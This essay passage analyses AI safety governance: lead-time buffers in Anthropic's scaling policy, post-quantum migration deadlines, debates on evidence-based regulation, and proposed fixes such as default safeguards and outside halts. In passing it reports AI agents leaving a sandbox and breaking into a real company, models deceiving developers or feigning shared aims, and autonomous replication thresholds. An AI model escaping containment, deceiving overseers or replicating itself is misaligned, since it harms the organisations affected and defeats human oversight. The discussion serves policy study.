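To gain lead time, Anthropic's 2023 policy set its tests to trigger while a model still needed six times its effective compute to become dangerous. If effective compute multiplies by g every year, a buffer of size b lasts ln b ÷ ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At nine-fold annual growth, a six-fold buffer lasts ln 6 ÷ ln 9 = 1.79 ÷ 2.20 = 0.82 years, or about 9.8 months. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the buffer lasts about 4.9 months.

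These growth rates are illustrative. The nine-fold figure comes from Anthropic's example of a normal year. In May 2025, Anthropic roughly estimated that growth averaged 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the initial training, though the 3 was an informal guess. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that computing power alone has grown five-fold a year since 2020 for frontier language models.

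The 2023 policy required tests every three months, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. A model could therefore reach the trigger level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The last column of the table shows how much of the buffer would remain by then.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | How long a six-fold buffer lasts | Time left at the next test, at worst |
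|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | Anthropic's example of a normal year | 9.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 35-fold | Anthropic's estimate for 2018–2024 | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 81-fold | Two nine-fold years in one | 4.9 months | 1.9 months |
| 1,225-fold | Two 35-fold years in one | 3.0 months | 0.7 months |

In the time left, the company would have to run the test, agree on what the result meant and finish the safeguards. Anthropic spent about a year and a half preparing its ASL-3 safeguards, so the buffer in every row would have been far too short if the company had started only when the trigger fired.

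The 2023 policy also called for pausing training if safeguards weren't ready. A pause stops the company's own model from improving, so the buffer has to last only until somebody notices that the model has crossed the threshold, however long the safeguards then take. If Anthropic found that a model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would lock down its weights at once and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

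In theory, the original design could meet the condition for Anthropic's own models, but it did nothing to slow anyone else's. The calculation relied on the six-fold figure, which Anthropic gave up in 2024, and the promise to pause, which it gave up in 2026. The calculation also assumed that danger rises smoothly with effective compute. A sudden jump in ability could use up the whole buffer between two tests.

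### Acting by date instead

Governments are responding to one danger from a machine that doesn't exist yet, without waiting for a trigger. Much of the encryption that protects payments and messages depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve them, but nobody has built one large and reliable enough to do so.

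Waiting for someone to demonstrate such a machine would be a poor plan, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from the US standards agency, calls this threat "harvest now, decrypt later". Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the problem as an inequality. An organisation should already be acting if

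x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to change its systems, and z is the number of years until the machine arrives.

US federal agencies have until 2031 to switch to post-quantum cryptography, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). Suppose an agency finishes at the end of that year, five years from now, and sends records that must stay secret for ten. Then x + y = 10 + 5 = 15, so its last records under the old encryption are safe only if nobody has the machine before the end of 2041. If the machine arrives in ten years, the agency would have to finish today to protect every ten-year secret it sends from now on. With the same arrival date, the agency would have five years to spare for a digital signature that only has to be trustworthy when someone checks it, because x is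 close to zero. It therefore makes sense to change the systems with the longest-lived secrets first, and NIST's guidance similarly prioritizes the most sensitive systems.

Nobody knows z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, and it can shrink without any improvement in hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA, a common type of encryption key, would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million, running for less than a week. That was still far beyond any machine of the time. The twenty-fold drop came from better theoretical methods, so an agency watching only for bigger machines would have missed it.

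Governments have responded by setting deadlines and then moving them earlier. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counts milestones in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier ones. The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026) highlights a 2030 deadline in its account of NIST's finalised roadmap. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the systems it oversees and has just urged their operators to move faster, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

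The NSA said that AI developers had privately disclosed discoveries affecting current cryptography (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). In response, American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and Britain's NCSC (National Cyber Security Centre) pointed organisations to its existing timelines. Officials see no immediate threat, but researchers expect the attacks to improve. Organisations that started early because of quantum computers now have less left to do, though hardly anyone had planned for this danger.

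The new algorithms might also have weaknesses, so Otto stresses agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly, over relying on any single algorithm. Collingridge recommended this kind of correctable decision.

Mosca's inequality resembles the lead-time condition, with y as the preparation time and z as the lead time. It has no detection time because nobody waits for a quantum computer to appear before preparing. Encryption suits this approach because the replacement algorithms already exist, and adopting them early costs money but stops no research. A government could treat the theft of AI models the same way by setting a date by which every frontier developer must be able to keep out criminal hackers, whatever the tests of its models show. Good security takes a long time to build, and engineers know roughly what it involves. A date is much less useful for a safeguard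 that nobody yet knows how to build.

### How much evidence should come first?

People who accept the lead-time condition can still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes back to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which warned that waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk if capabilities advanced suddenly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts both sides of the dilemma. It regards early measures as more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe.

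Bommasani, Arora and colleagues made the best-known case for caution about regulation in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of risk, since a law whose drafters don't understand the danger may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines, and pointed out that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in American and European rules. Days later, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science.

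*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that requiring too much evidence before acting makes evidence harder to get. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Some effects are hard to study in a laboratory, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to neglect them. A run of successes can also mislead people, as happened with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth.

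Casper and colleagues also accuse industries of using calls for evidence to delay regulation. Tobacco companies did this in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also note that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had business interests in AI that it didn't disclose.

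The failure to disclose was a fault, but it doesn't settle the argument. The 2024 article also asked for more transparency, a system for detecting dangers early and possibly a public register of capable models, none of which helps a company avoid oversight. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because doctors already had patients to study. A better precedent in the same paper is the ozone layer, where scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

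Casper and colleagues' most useful point is the distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, such as releasing a certain model. Process rules cover how a developer works, for example by requiring it to register a model, report incidents or write down its risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule. They think it is a reason not to delay process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence and a mistaken one only gives some companies a little extra paperwork.

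This seems right, and it removes much of the dispute. In their later report for California, Bommasani and colleagues counted modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harm. Process rules also help with the lead-time condition, because officials who already receive test results and incident reports will detect a crossing sooner, but these rules do not shorten the time it takes to build safeguards.

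The 2024 article proposed a blueprint that would match future conditions, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that this is very close to an if-then commitment, and that a blueprint is too slow if legislators start work only once the condition is met. If passing a law takes another 24 months, the preparation time must include them. At nine-fold annual growth, effective compute would rise 81-fold before the law passed. Transformer argued that governments should require companies to make and keep if-then commitments, but that it was too early to write particular thresholds into law.

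### Thresholds that people might have written in 2020

Another criticism of triggers is that people move them. Suppose somebody in 2020 had drafted a commitment to pause AI development if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Some critics argue that models have since done such things or come close, so companies should act as though they had signed it. They call this a retroactive if-then commitment. They want companies to pause until safety researchers at least agree on what precautions are necessary, and they think a model that looks dangerous should be enough to justify the pause, even without proof that it is dangerous.

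The thought experiment is useful because people get used to each advance. In 2020, a group of AI agents leaving a sandbox and breaking into a real company would probably have looked like a clear reason to stop. After this happened in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training but resumed it within weeks.

As a rule for companies, though, the idea relies too much on hindsight. The critics are choosing today which lines people would have drawn in 2020, so they can easily pick ones that models have since crossed. An actual commitment is better evidence. In 2023, Anthropic set a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep copies of itself running without human help. A model that succeeded on half of a list of test tasks would need ASL-3 protections. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this level of ability didn't justify those protections and turned the threshold into a checkpoint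 that would prompt more tests.

Anthropic may have moved the threshold to suit itself, or it may have learned that it had set the threshold in the wrong place. The second explanation is more convincing. Anthropic said it had chosen the threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what to worry about, and it added a threshold for automated AI research in the same revision. Painter, who works for a nonprofit that doesn't sell models, says he also came to see automated research as the more important turning point, because once it happens nobody can confidently say what a model will be unable to do next.

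### When an early rule goes wrong

The main risk in acting early is that a rule targets the wrong hazard, and the replication threshold is an example. Acting early can also waste effort. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, so it moved to every six months. More frequent tests shorten the wait for the next one, but a hurried test is more likely to miss that a model has crossed a threshold, which delays detection.

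An early rule can also lose support. Some companies near the frontier have fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that meeting the proposed security standards might mean stopping all research and moving the whole team onto security. If the danger then takes years to appear, such a company will be hard to persuade again.

These objections count most against detailed laws. Karnofsky (2024) observes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a company can revise its own policy as often as it likes, while every change to a law means another political battle. But he thinks it could take decades for AI risk management to become as rigorous as risk management in nuclear power. He recommends treating early commitments like early software, which a company releases unfinished and keeps improving. Governments could require companies to publish their practices,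 or set up expert institutes with limited powers, and leave the details open.

That is sensible advice for process rules. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, as his article discloses, and the approach suits companies that want to keep control of the details. It also lets a company remove a commitment as easily as improve it. This weakness became clearer after he wrote, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause.

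### Testing the repairs

One of several proposals for making triggers fire in time is to use an earlier proxy. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached this checkpoint, and would then start testing for the full automated-research threshold. Preparation starts earlier this way, so it is more likely to finish in time.

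Nobody knows how long the gap between the proxy and the danger will be, and it can change. A proxy can also miss the danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while scoring badly on general tests. Early proxies therefore work best when they trigger something undemanding, such as more testing, so that a false alarm does little harm. Painter suggests that companies may have to use incident reports or measures of how people use a model. Those depend on small failures coming before large ones, as they did in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

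Widening the buffer quickly becomes unmanageable, because covering T years at an annual growth factor of g requires a buffer of g^T. Suppose detection takes three months and the safeguards take 18, for a total of 1.75 years. At nine-fold annual growth, the buffer would have to be 9^1.75, or about 47-fold. Doubling the speed of progress squares the required buffer, in this case to 81^1.75, or about 2,187-fold.

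Anthropic couldn't forecast well enough to maintain a six-fold buffer, so a forecast across a 47-fold gap would be little more than a guess. A 47-fold buffer would also trigger safeguards on models nearly two years away from being dangerous. A company would have its safeguards on almost all the time, so it would have little reason to forecast.

Another way to fix late triggers is to require safeguards by default until a developer shows that a model is safe without them. The *International AI Safety Report* contrasts this approach with rules that wait for new evidence of risk. Protection no longer depends on anyone noticing that a model has crossed a threshold, so slow detection doesn't delay it. If the safeguards take longer than expected, the release is late and the public isn't exposed in the meantime. Anthropic used a limited version of this approach in 2025, when it treated a model as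 having crossed the biology threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

The cost depends on the safeguard. Filters and monitoring are light enough to use on many harmless models, as OpenAI already does with its monitoring. Protection against theft by a foreign state is so expensive that requiring it of every developer until they could prove their model harmless would amount to a ban for all but the richest companies, and perhaps for them too. The default also has to apply during development, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

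The last fix is to give someone outside the companies the authority to halt development. A halt preserves whatever lead time remains, so preparation can take as long as it needs, and only detection and the decision to halt have to be quick. A company can pause on its own, but its rivals keep going, and it can reverse its decision.

An outside authority would fix those weaknesses only if it could see what was happening inside the companies and act within weeks. A regulator that had to wait for a company's report, commission its own tests and then defend its order in court could easily use up the lead time it was trying to save. Permanent evaluators inside the companies would help the regulator see what was happening. A law could help it act quickly by letting it order a short halt on reasonable suspicion and requiring better evidence to extend the halt.

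Such an order would apply only within one country. Some campaigners have proposed a treaty under which the United States, China and other countries would halt potentially unsafe training once their national AI safety institutes judged that it was too close to a loss of human control. Sceptics ask how the signatories would check on one another, and whether it is wise to go that close and rely on being able to stop. The treaty would still have to meet the lead-time condition, using the slowest institute's detection time and the fastest developer's lead time.
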